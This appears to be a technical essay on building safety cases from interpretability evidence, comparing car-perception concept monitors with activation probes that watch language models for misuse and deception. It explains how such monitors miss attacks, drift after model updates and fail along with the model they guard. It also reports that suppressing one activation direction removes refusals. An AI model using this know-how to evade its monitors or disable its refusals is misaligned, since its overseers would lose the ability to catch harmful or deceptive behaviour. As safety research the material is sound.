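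A more basic problem with the digit 3 is that it appears on only one speed-limit sign in the German collection, the sign for 30 kilometres per hour, and always in the same place. The direction the researchers found might therefore represent the whole sign rather than the digit. A sign for 130 would help to distinguish the two. To test whether the network uses the direction, they could remove it from the activations and check whether the network still recognised 30 signs. They suggest the derivative as a measure of a concept's influence, but the published results cover only overlap. Schwalbe (2023) wrote in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* that a method of obtaining evidence must measure what the argument needs, be known to work and be correctly applied. The digit experiment does not meet the first condition, because the goal is about the concepts a network uses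 and overlap measures only what people can read out of it.

### Heads, limbs and missing people

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used concepts found inside a detector to look for its errors. They started from the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". If the detector's activations indicate an arm but it reports no person there, it has probably missed someone.

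Detectors produce scores and not plain yes-or-no answers, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. They compared several versions, including one named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. In this version, the truth of "if *A* then *B*" is

min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the truth values of *A* and *B*. Suppose that at one pixel the score for "arm" is 0.5 and the score for "wrist" is 0.4. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds them, up to a maximum of 1, so the score for "body part" is 0.9. If the score for "person" is 0.2, the rule's truth value is min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.3. The alarm value is 1 minus this, or 0.7. In general, the alarm equals the amount by which the body-part score exceeds the person score, and it is zero if the person score is at least as high.

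Ordinary logic with a cut-off of 0.5 would raise a full alarm here too. But it would also raise one for a body-part score of 0.51 and a person score of 0.49, where the Łukasiewicz alarm is only 0.02. The fuzzy versions performed slightly better overall, and clearly better when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold.

The researchers tested the rule on two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, without retraining either. Both had been trained on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The concepts were eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle, so the eye had to represent the whole head. Overlap scores ranged from 0.142 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.436 for eyes in Mask R-CNN.

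The alarms were fairly informative at the pixel level. A randomly chosen pixel from a missed person had a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen other pixel about 83% of the time for Mask R-CNN and up to 85% for EfficientDet. For whole images, the figures were only 63% and 70%. Schwalbe and colleagues give two settings for EfficientDet. In one, at least 95% of alarms are correct, but the monitor finds only about a tenth of the faulty images. In the other, it finds at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms are correct.

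The second setting is not much more useful than flagging every image. The published scores imply that about 58% of EfficientDet's images were faulty by the study's definition, so flagging every image would give 58% precision. To find 98% of the faulty images with 60% precision, the monitor has to flag about 95% of all images. The Mask R-CNN results have the same weakness. With 27.7% of images faulty, flagging everything would score 0.975 on a measure that strongly favours finding every fault, and no version of the monitor scored higher. The results therefore support the conclusion that a single rule can reveal a substantial share of errors when the aim is to locate suspicious regions, but they are weak evidence that it can help decide which images to trust.

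The rule also cannot show when the network misses a person completely. If the body-part and person scores are both 0.1, the rule is fully satisfied. The detectors' average consistency scores of 0.975 to 0.994 are therefore less impressive than they look, because most pixels show no body part and satisfy the rule automatically.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to catch false detections of people. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023) notes that such errors can make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. The alarms ranked EfficientDet's false detections above its correct ones about 98.6% of the time. But only 0.03% of its detections were false by the study's definition, so most alarms would be wrong at almost any useful threshold. The best F1 score, which combines precision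 and recall, was 0.118 out of 1. Developers looking for rare harmful acts by a frontier model would face the same difficulty, even with a very good concept detector.

The most practical findings came from examining the images that broke the first rule most severely. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person split the view of them into pieces. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Engineers can collect more such images for training and testing. They should also examine the rule itself. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy could make safety guarantees unfair, for instance to someone with a missing limb.

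### Whether ordinary networks are organised by concept

All of this assumes that a network trained only on its task will organise its activations in a way that people can rely on. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Feifel trained a conventional detector to find pedestrians and mark their heads, torsos, arms and legs. On synthetic street scenes, its overlap score for clearly visible people nearby was about 0.90.

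Feifel then computed the average activation for each body part and measured how far individual activations were from that average. The distances for real legs and other body parts overlapped heavily with those for background. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect separation, the conventional detector scored −0.19 at the strictest setting. A second detector, which Feifel had trained to draw the activations for each body part towards a fixed concept vector and push background away, scored 0.91.

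The conventional detector may still have had a direction for "leg" despite this result, and the high overlap score shows that the information was available. A direction divides activations into two sides, and the activations for legs can be widely scattered and still lie on the correct side. An assessor therefore cannot infer from a good read-out that the activations form a compact group. Scattered activations may be more likely to cross the boundary when conditions change.

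Feifel's next comparison supports that concern. When both detectors learned only from synthetic scenes and then processed real photographs, the overlap score was 0.60 for the concept-based detector and 0.48 for the conventional one. It is less clear whether the concept-based detector misses fewer pedestrians. In tests on synthetic scenes, an average miss rate for clearly visible people nearby fell from 2.71% to 2.44% with one underlying network but rose from 3.24% to 3.38% with another. The separation score also partly measures what Feifel trained the concept-based detector to do. Burton required such evidence to show a clear correlation between the internal property and the remaining failures, and these figures do not establish one.

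Feifel, Bonarens and Köster argued in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that later analysis supports a safety case only if the designers made the network interpretable from the start. They built a detector that compares activations with learned examples called prototypes. Its average miss rate was 13.8%, compared with about 15% for a simplified conventional detector and 11.0% for the full conventional one. The layers that produced the activations remained opaque. Feifel adds in the 2025 thesis that people found it hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another.

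Requiring interpretability from the start seems too strict. If engineers change a concept inside a conventional network and the output changes as they predicted, they have learned something about that network, even though it wasn't designed to be interpretable. Frontier developers would also find the requirement very hard to meet, because they would have to choose the concepts before training a model whose abilities they discover only afterwards.

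### Concepts in language models

Researchers can find directions in a language model in the same way, using passages of text in place of photographs. Sparse autoencoders can suggest further candidates. They approximate the activations *h* as

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*(*f*) *d*(*f*)

where the sum runs over the features *f*. Each feature has a direction *d*(*f*) and an activation *z*(*f*). *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research, uses this formula and treats each direction as something researchers can add to the model's activations to test its effect.

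*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that researchers have found features that are active on text about deception. These seem relevant to a safety case, but a feature's label describes the text, not what the model is doing. A deception feature might be active when a model summarises a spy novel, warns a customer about fraud or lies to its user. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a related risk, that a label "names an activation regime rather than a causal axis", meaning that it may describe when a feature is active but not what the feature does.

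The car argument also needs a list of essential concepts and rules about them, and there is no agreed list for safe general behaviour. Even for honesty, a rule such as "if the deception feature is active, the model must refuse" would block the novel summary and the fraud warning. The rule about heads and limbs has exceptions, such as dolls and statues, but they are rare on a road. For a general-purpose model, legitimate exceptions could easily outnumber violations.

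*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Continental method with a language model. It defines "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link, and detects each one from the model's activations. Safety staff combine the elements into rules they can read and edit. In one example, the system refuses if the model is creating content and directing someone to click, grant access or give personal information. This rule describes phishing messages more precisely than a general "cybercrime" detector would.

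To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect hundreds of short texts for each element and record the model's activations as it revises each text while told to think about that element. This improved detection, but it also makes it less clear what the detector has learned. It may partly recognise a model following an instruction to think about threats, rather than a model making a threat. Some evidence suggests that the detector works beyond the cases it was trained on. They trained it on one element at a time, yet it found several elements active on the same token in 54% of the malicious conversations it caught.

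The rules still depend on their wording and timing. In most of the experiments, an element counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. The phishing rule could therefore apply to a conversation in which the model drafts a recipe and, much later, tells the user which button to click. Rozenfeld and colleagues decided against sparse autoencoders partly because they may not find the concepts a safety policy needs. This seriously limits their use for the "essential concepts" goal, since a missing feature may mean only that the autoencoder did not find it. Other negative results on sparse autoencoders add to that doubt.

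### Changing a concept to see what happens

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) puts the remedy plainly: closing the gap between a matching label and a causal claim "requires an intervention, not another measurement". Researchers use two main interventions. In steering, they add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations. In ablation, they remove the concept by setting the activations' component along that direction to its average value. For a direction *d* of length 1 and average activations *μ*, the changed activations *h′* are

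steering: *h′* = *h* + *αd*

ablation: *h′* = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*)·*d*) *d*

where *α* sets the strength. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output. Ablation tests whether the model normally depends on it, which is closer to what the Continental template requires. For the traffic-sign network, engineers could ablate the direction for "3" and expect errors on the 30 sign but not on the others.

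Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can disrupt the model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one human language from another, therefore compares each steering test with pushes of the same size in random directions. If a random push has the same effect, the steering result shows nothing about the concept. A safety case should include this comparison.

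How researchers choose the steering strength also matters. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge compares steered text with unsteered text and gives separate scores from 0 to 100 for movement towards the concept and for coherence. For each of 1,000 features, the study keeps the highest score among the strengths tried. This is reasonable for comparing ways of finding features, since every method gets the same advantage. In a safety case, it would overstate how reliably a feature works, so the developer should fix the strength beforehand or report the results for every strength tried.

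A test that finds no effect can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a check on a small artificial network that at first pushed a feature the wrong way, because the matching direction pointed opposite to the one expected. The measured effect was exactly zero until the sign was corrected. The paper's own software tests caught the mistake, but a developer without them might have reported that the feature had no influence. Language models can also compensate for a disabled component, which work cited in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) calls the hydra effect. A model might therefore behave the same way after ablation even though it normally relies on the concept.

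In one of the clearest positive results, researchers suppressed a single direction in several chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. *From Correlation to Cause* infers that some safety training may leave "a single causal bottleneck". The experiment is good evidence that the models use the concept of refusal, but it weakens the case that they are safe. A safety engineer would call the direction a single point of failure, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then suppress it.

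For narrow vision systems, engineers often have a simpler option. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* estimates how much each body part matters by changing the input image and observing the detector's output, without using its activations. Internal interventions are most valuable when nobody can write an input that changes one idea and leaves everything else the same. For example, adding a statement to the prompt that the user is malicious also changes the words the model processes. Researchers can instead keep the prompt fixed and strengthen the model's internal direction for "malicious user."

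### Where a partial list could work

A developer can write rules for one named hazard without a complete theory of safe behaviour. For example, chemists and security specialists can list nerve agents, their ingredients, the steps for making them and common ways of evading purchase controls. They might then require that whenever the concepts "nerve agent" and "production instructions" are both active in the network, "refusal" is active too.

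The developer can use the same arithmetic as for pedestrians. In Łukasiewicz logic, "*A* and *B*" has the value max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). If the two hazard concepts score 0.9 and 0.8, their combined score is 0.7. With a refusal score of 0.1, the rule's truth value is 0.4 and the alarm is 0.6. Before relying on that number, the developer would need to show that the probes work on paraphrases, other languages and coded requests. Ablating the "nerve agent" direction should also reduce refusals of dangerous requests while leaving other refusals largely unchanged. If it does, the model probably relies on recognising the hazard rather than on something incidental, such as a suspicious tone.

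The developer could then claim only that the model refuses at a measured rate when a request activates these concepts. The claim would not cover a user who divides the work into questions that each look like ordinary chemistry, or a compound that the specialists left out. The developer would need separate evidence, such as attempts by expert attackers, to estimate how often such requests succeed. But a reviewer could see which part of the hazard the internal evidence covers.

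Rules about where an instruction comes from may be even more suitable. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to process email, and the model must follow employees' instructions but ignore any in the messages it reads. Engineers can look for a direction that separates the two sources, swap it between otherwise identical instructions and check whether the model's actions change. They also know the right answer for every test message because they choose the source of each instruction. The company could therefore set a maximum error rate before deployment, much as Hawkins did for stop signs, and generate enough labelled messages to test it.

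## Monitoring a model's internal states during use

A developer can also run concept detectors like these while people are using a model, and have them raise an alarm when a worrying pattern of activations appears. This follows the old engineering practice of accepting a component that engineers cannot fully understand or perfect if a separate mechanism catches its failures before they cause harm. For example, nobody can guarantee that every transistor in a car's microcontroller will keep working. As *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) explains, manufacturers therefore build in safety mechanisms that detect faults and either put the chip into a safe state or warn other components.

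ISO 26262 has similar measures for software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) lists graceful degradation, meaning reduced operation after an error, as highly recommended for ASIL C. ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. The body-part rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tested was a monitor of this kind for a pedestrian detector. A frontier developer taking this approach would need good evidence about the monitor but would not have to explain how the whole model works.

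### Diagnostic coverage

Hardware engineers measure a safety mechanism by its diagnostic coverage, the probability that it detects a fault that exists. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) writes this as

*C* = *P*(detection | fault)

ISO 26262 sets targets for a closely related number, the single-point fault metric. Texas Instruments (2022) defines it as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing single-point faults, meaning faults that can violate a safety goal on their own. The targets are 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. Engineers often use the same numbers for individual safety mechanisms. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), for instance, the mechanism covers 99% of faults at ASIL D and 90% at ASIL B.

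These percentages are useful because engineers can combine them with known failure rates. Suppose a control unit has dangerous random faults at a rate of 900 FIT (failures per billion hours). Coverage of 90% leaves 90 FIT, and coverage of 99% leaves 9. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits as 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and 10 for ASIL D, so the unit would meet the ASIL B limit with 90% coverage and the ASIL D limit with 99%.

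A probe's 95% detection rate on harmful requests means something different from 95% coverage of random hardware failures, because a trained network's errors are systematic. The same input will usually produce the same error in every copy of the network, and *SISSA* (2024) notes that such failures are hard to quantify with probabilities. Random hardware failures follow a probability distribution, and a failed transistor in one car is little evidence about the next car. As a result, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ISO 26262 tolerates a very low error rate in hardware, but developers must carefully assess every failure of a software component on its test set.

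Chip engineers can list the faults they want to detect, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and inject them to measure coverage, but nobody can list every harmful conversation a probe should detect. Probability is still useful for learned components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines reliability as the chance of an error on a random input from an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. Measuring a probe's detection rate requires a similar profile of harmful requests. If a new kind of request becomes popular, the rate may fall even though the model and the probe are unchanged. Applying the 99% target from ISO 26262 to a probe would therefore be a mistake.

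### From labelled examples to an alarm

Google uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how the researchers trained them. Security experts labelled attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers added ordinary traffic, ran all the prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded the activations for every token at one layer near the middle of the model. They trained the probes on these activations and labels, without changing Gemini.

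The probe has to combine its scores for individual tokens into one score for the prompt. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. A simple probe that averaged its scores missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. The researchers' preferred probe averages the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

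Kramár and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Someone concerned mainly about catastrophic attacks might choose very different weights, so a safety case should explain its weights as well as report the error rates.

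Anthropic's probe for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reads activations from every layer and averages its scores over 16 tokens during training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that using fewer layers let more attacks through. Even a probe on every layer adds little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The team estimates that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

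An alarm also has to come in time to stop a harmful answer. Google's published experiments cover only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe also scores the answer as the model writes it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar probe from the company Reflection AI. In speed tests, the system held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and a separate processor for the probe, this reduced output by only 0.6%.

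After an alarm, the system can refuse, stop writing or ask for a second check. Stopping is usually safe in a chat, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. Chip designers face the same problem, and Accellera's *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms* notes that a fault in the active part of a safety mechanism may itself violate a safety goal. The safety case therefore has to cover harm from false alarms too.

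### How well misuse probes perform

Reflection AI's probe has the best published detection figures for long agent tasks. Alfano and colleagues divided recorded sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set the thresholds for both the probe and the language model to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, but the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the test set.

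The probe's false-alarm rate was only 0.56% on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The harmless sessions in the main test were much harder, so neither false-alarm rate is informative without a description of the traffic. The detection rate is probably somewhat too high. A language model labelled the chunks by working through a series of policy questions, and the test excluded chunks on which it could not reach a clear answer, where a probe would be most likely to fail.

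### Deception is harder to test

A misuse probe looks for content that an expert could usually recognise in the text, but when a model is deceiving its users, the text may look normal. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception using pairs of prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers then add the same reply after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the", and ignore the final words that would make it true or false. Any difference in activations therefore comes from the instruction. The probe achieved an AUC-ROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

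Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got an average score of 0.689 over ten datasets. The score was only 0.374 on a dataset where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. This is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Replacing the prompts with the best single alternative raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, but an operator would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect. They add that earlier researchers found such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

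Other results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90% accuracy at best in telling deceptive arguments from honest ones, but only chance accuracy on models with 1.5 billion parameters. These findings may not conflict with the poor ones, because the lies in *Rift* were requested in the prompts. A probe may detect that a model is following an instruction to lie but miss a lie that serves the model's own aim.

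Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers cannot yet measure how much strategic deception a probe misses, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on reflex, with no intention of misleading her, and a model playing a liar may only be acting out the role. Until researchers have clear examples, developers cannot give a credible detection rate for strategic deception, the kind that matters most.

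### When harmful interactions are rare

Even a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people have a million interactions with a model each day, and ten are harmful. A probe detects 95% of harmful interactions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. On average it catches 9.5 of the ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

*P*(harmful | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

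where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of interactions that are harmful. Here the answer is about 0.095%, or one alarm in roughly 1,050. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms would take more than 830 hours to review. Perfect detection would barely help, because it would catch only half an interaction more per day.

Developers therefore send the probe's alarms to a slower, more accurate checker, often another language model. Suppose this checker confirms 90% of the harmful interactions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. People would then have about 109 alarms to review, which would take about nine hours.

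| Arrangement | Harmful interactions caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |
| Probe and second check | 8.55 | 100 | 7.9% |
| Probe and second check that wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms | 8.55 | 2,000 | 0.43% |

The last row is included because the checker receives only traffic that the probe has already flagged, such as a security lecturer's questions about real attacks. A checker with a 1% error rate on ordinary traffic could easily have a 20% error rate on these cases, so developers should measure its error rate on flagged traffic. The checker also cannot recover anything the probe missed. In the example, overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%, so developers often set the probe's threshold low and let the checker handle many more alarms.

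Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's two-stage monitoring system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. A probe of the model's internal states sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For a million interactions, that means 55,000 second checks and 500 final flags. If ten interactions were harmful and the system caught them all, 98% of the flags would still be false. The trial does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. To assess that, Anthropic relied on people trying to defeat the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

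In Google's arrangement, the probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with very high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

For agents, it also matters whether the developer counts false alarms per step or per task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate at each step gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps, if the alarms are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). An operator who saw only the per-step rate would badly underestimate how often the monitor interrupts useful work.

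Gao also shows why a high AUC-ROC is not enough. Gao tested whether probes could predict when an agent would follow instructions planted in its tool results. One probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao's main probe caught two. AUC-ROC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms for any operator to accept.

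To certify a low false-alarm rate, developers also need enough harmless examples. If they set the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent examples, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most *α* when

(1 − *α*)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

This takes 59 examples for a rate of 5% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Large companies can probably collect that many ordinary conversations, but a hospital adapting a model to its own work may struggle to.

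### Failures shared by the model and its monitor

A safety mechanism does little good against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the mechanism and the component it protects. To find such risks, engineers look for fault-containment regions, which *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) defines as sets of subsystems that share resources and can be affected by a single fault. A model and a probe that reads its activations belong to the same region. If the model does not recognise an unusual description of a nerve agent, it may answer a request that it should refuse, and the probe may have nothing to detect.

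Suppose the model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests and the probe misses 5% of them. If these failures are independent, 0.05% of harmful requests get past both. But if the probe misses half of the requests that the model wrongly answers, 0.5% get through, ten times as many. The safety case therefore depends on the probe's detection rate on harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

Alfano and colleagues tested a probe by replaying recorded attacks on Beam, Reflection AI's model. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts had succeeded. With it, only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged, so the probe caught about 93% of the successes. This is good evidence against a severe common-cause problem, at least for these attacks. The result looks weaker when counted by harmful behaviour instead of by attempt. Before monitoring, 77 of 88 behaviours had at least one successful attack, and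 16 still had one that the probe missed.

The probe and the second check can share weaknesses too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores from two text classifiers, so following a probe with a text classifier seems better than using two text classifiers. But both methods used largely the same training data, and the labels for the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 came from a classifier that Anthropic had built from that model. If that classifier did not recognise a dangerous technique, the probe could easily miss it too.

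Gao adds that, in theory, a model's activations contain no information about the situation that an ideal observer with the same text and a copy of the model would lack, because the model computes them from that text. A probe can still be more accurate than a real text classifier or use less compute, but access to activations does not by itself make its evidence independent of the text.

### Changes in use and changes to the model

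A monitor can also become less reliable when the traffic changes. Google's preferred probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included conversations of that kind. Gao set a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, but the main probe's rate on new cases was 18.7%. Reflection AI's probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the long sessions its developers had trained it for, but 78.7% of isolated harmful requests from another test.

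Updating a model can also make a probe less accurate, because further training can change the activations that the probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUC-ROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a narrower set of examples, did so in 43% to 54%.

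Probes for personal information were the worst affected. Their performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe requests from unsafe ones that looked similar. In most cases the activations still contained the information, but no longer quite in the pattern that the old probe detected. Duan could therefore often repair a probe without new labels. Realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 stale cases in a targeted test. Both models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so frontier developers should repeat the test on their own models.

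A probe can stop working after a model update without any visible sign. Hardware engineers set a separate target for such latent faults, which can go unnoticed until another fault makes them dangerous, and chips often run self-tests to find them. Developers can similarly test a probe by replaying known harmful and harmless examples after every model update, before releasing the new version. The safety case should name the tested model version and should not cover a later version until the probe passes the same test on it.

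### What a monitor can support in a safety case

Monitoring supports a claim about a defined hazard much better than a claim that a model is safe in general. For nerve agents, part of the argument might look like this:

- Goal: In this product, monitoring stops at least 80% of requests for nerve-agent instructions that the model would otherwise answer.
  - Context: the model version, languages and conversation lengths that the developer tested.
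  - Goal: The probe and second check together detect these requests.
    - Solution: detection rate on requests that the model failed to refuse.
  - Goal: The system responds before the user receives usable instructions.
    - Solution: timing tests on complete conversations.
  - Goal: The probe still works on the current model.
    - Solution: results of the replay after the latest update.

Even this claim applies only to individual requests. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of detection, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of evading detection at least once. The developer would have to show that an alarm leads to action against the account, such as a suspension, before claiming that monitoring reduces the number of people who obtain instructions by 80%.

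The absence of an alarm is also evidence about the defined hazard. In the example with a million interactions, a random interaction has a 10 in a million chance of being harmful, which falls to about 0.5 in a million if the probe raises no alarm. The calculation applies only to hazards the probe was trained to detect. Alfano and colleagues write that extending their method to biological weapons would require suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations.

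For deception, there is no reliable detection rate to put into the calculation. An alarm from a deception probe can still be a good reason to investigate, and a developer might reasonably run several probes for different kinds of deception. But a month without alarms would be weak evidence that the model had been honest. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider its internal monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence.

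## Showing that an interpretability result can be trusted

Any interpretability result belongs in a safety case only if the method would have given a different result for a different model. A deception probe that never raises an alarm is not evidence of honesty if it would also have raised none for a deceptive model. Developers therefore also need an argument that the method itself can be trusted. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides an early template for such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

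### Right method, right context, right format

The template's top goal is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers fill in what "interpretable" and "context" mean for their system, and then support the goal with three others:

- Right method: the method provides the type of explanation that the claim needs, and it is suitably faithful to the model.
- Right context: the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
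- Right format: the audience can understand the explanation and finds it relevant.

The type of explanation a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim. A heat map of one braking decision can help investigators after a crash, but a claim about all future braking needs a method that covers the whole model. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that has to explain accidents afterwards with one that cannot allow an accident and so has to predict what the model will do. Frontier developers have to make such predictions for catastrophic risks.

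The template's worked example is a DeepMind system that reads retinal scans. One network converts the scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Ward and Habli claim that retinal clinicians can follow the system's overall logic because its two steps closely resemble how clinicians reach a diagnosis. The context is the clinic, where clinicians see the map alongside every diagnosis, and the format is the map itself. The method counts as faithful by definition, because the structure that clinicians see is the system's actual structure.

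This supports a fairly small claim, that a clinician who sees a badly drawn map has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, since the second network works from the map. But both networks remain opaque, as Ward and Habli acknowledge, and the second may respond to some detail of the map that no clinician would consider. A frontier model's written reasoning offers less transparency than the tissue map, because the model's answer can also depend on information carried forward in its activations.

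Ward and Habli want developers to evaluate how satisfying an explanation is separately from how faithful it is. For a frontier model, the audience may be a few executives deciding on a release. A line such as "deception feature: inactive" is easy for them to read, but it could mislead them if nobody has shown that the label is accurate. The template has a place for evidence of faithfulness, but most of the effort goes into finding that evidence.

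### Attaching the argument to one piece of evidence

An assurance claim point links a confidence argument to the place in the safety case that needs it. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed this in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) because safety cases were mixing claims about the system with claims about the quality of the tests, which made them long and hard to review. In their approach, the main argument contains only claims about the system and its parts. The reasons for believing those claims go into separate confidence arguments, and a small black rectangle on the diagram marks where each one applies. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists the confidence argument among the areas that changed in the current version of GSN.

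A confidence argument has to convince a sceptic that there are grounds for the assertion, that the writer has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps assurance deficits. For the company whose model processes email, part of the safety case might look like this:

- Goal: The model uses the source of an instruction to decide whether to act on it.
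  - Solution: results of swapping the internal direction for "source" in test emails.
    - Assurance claim point: these results are good enough to support the goal.
      - Goal: There are grounds to trust the results.
        - Solution: changes of the same size in random directions rarely altered the model's actions.
        - Solution: the swap also worked on emails that engineers had not used to find the direction.
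      - Goal: The engineers have identified the remaining gaps.
        - Solution: a list of untested languages, attachments and conversation lengths.
      - Goal: The remaining gaps are acceptable.
        - Solution: the product rejects untested languages and attachments, and ends long conversations.

The company satisfies the last goal by restricting the product, which may be easier than testing every language. It can't ignore the gap, because tests in other languages might produce evidence against the claim. For example, the swap may have no effect on French emails, and nobody would know without trying it. Some gaps come from simple mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues mention testers who accidentally test a different version of the system, and engineers could just as easily record activations from last week's model.

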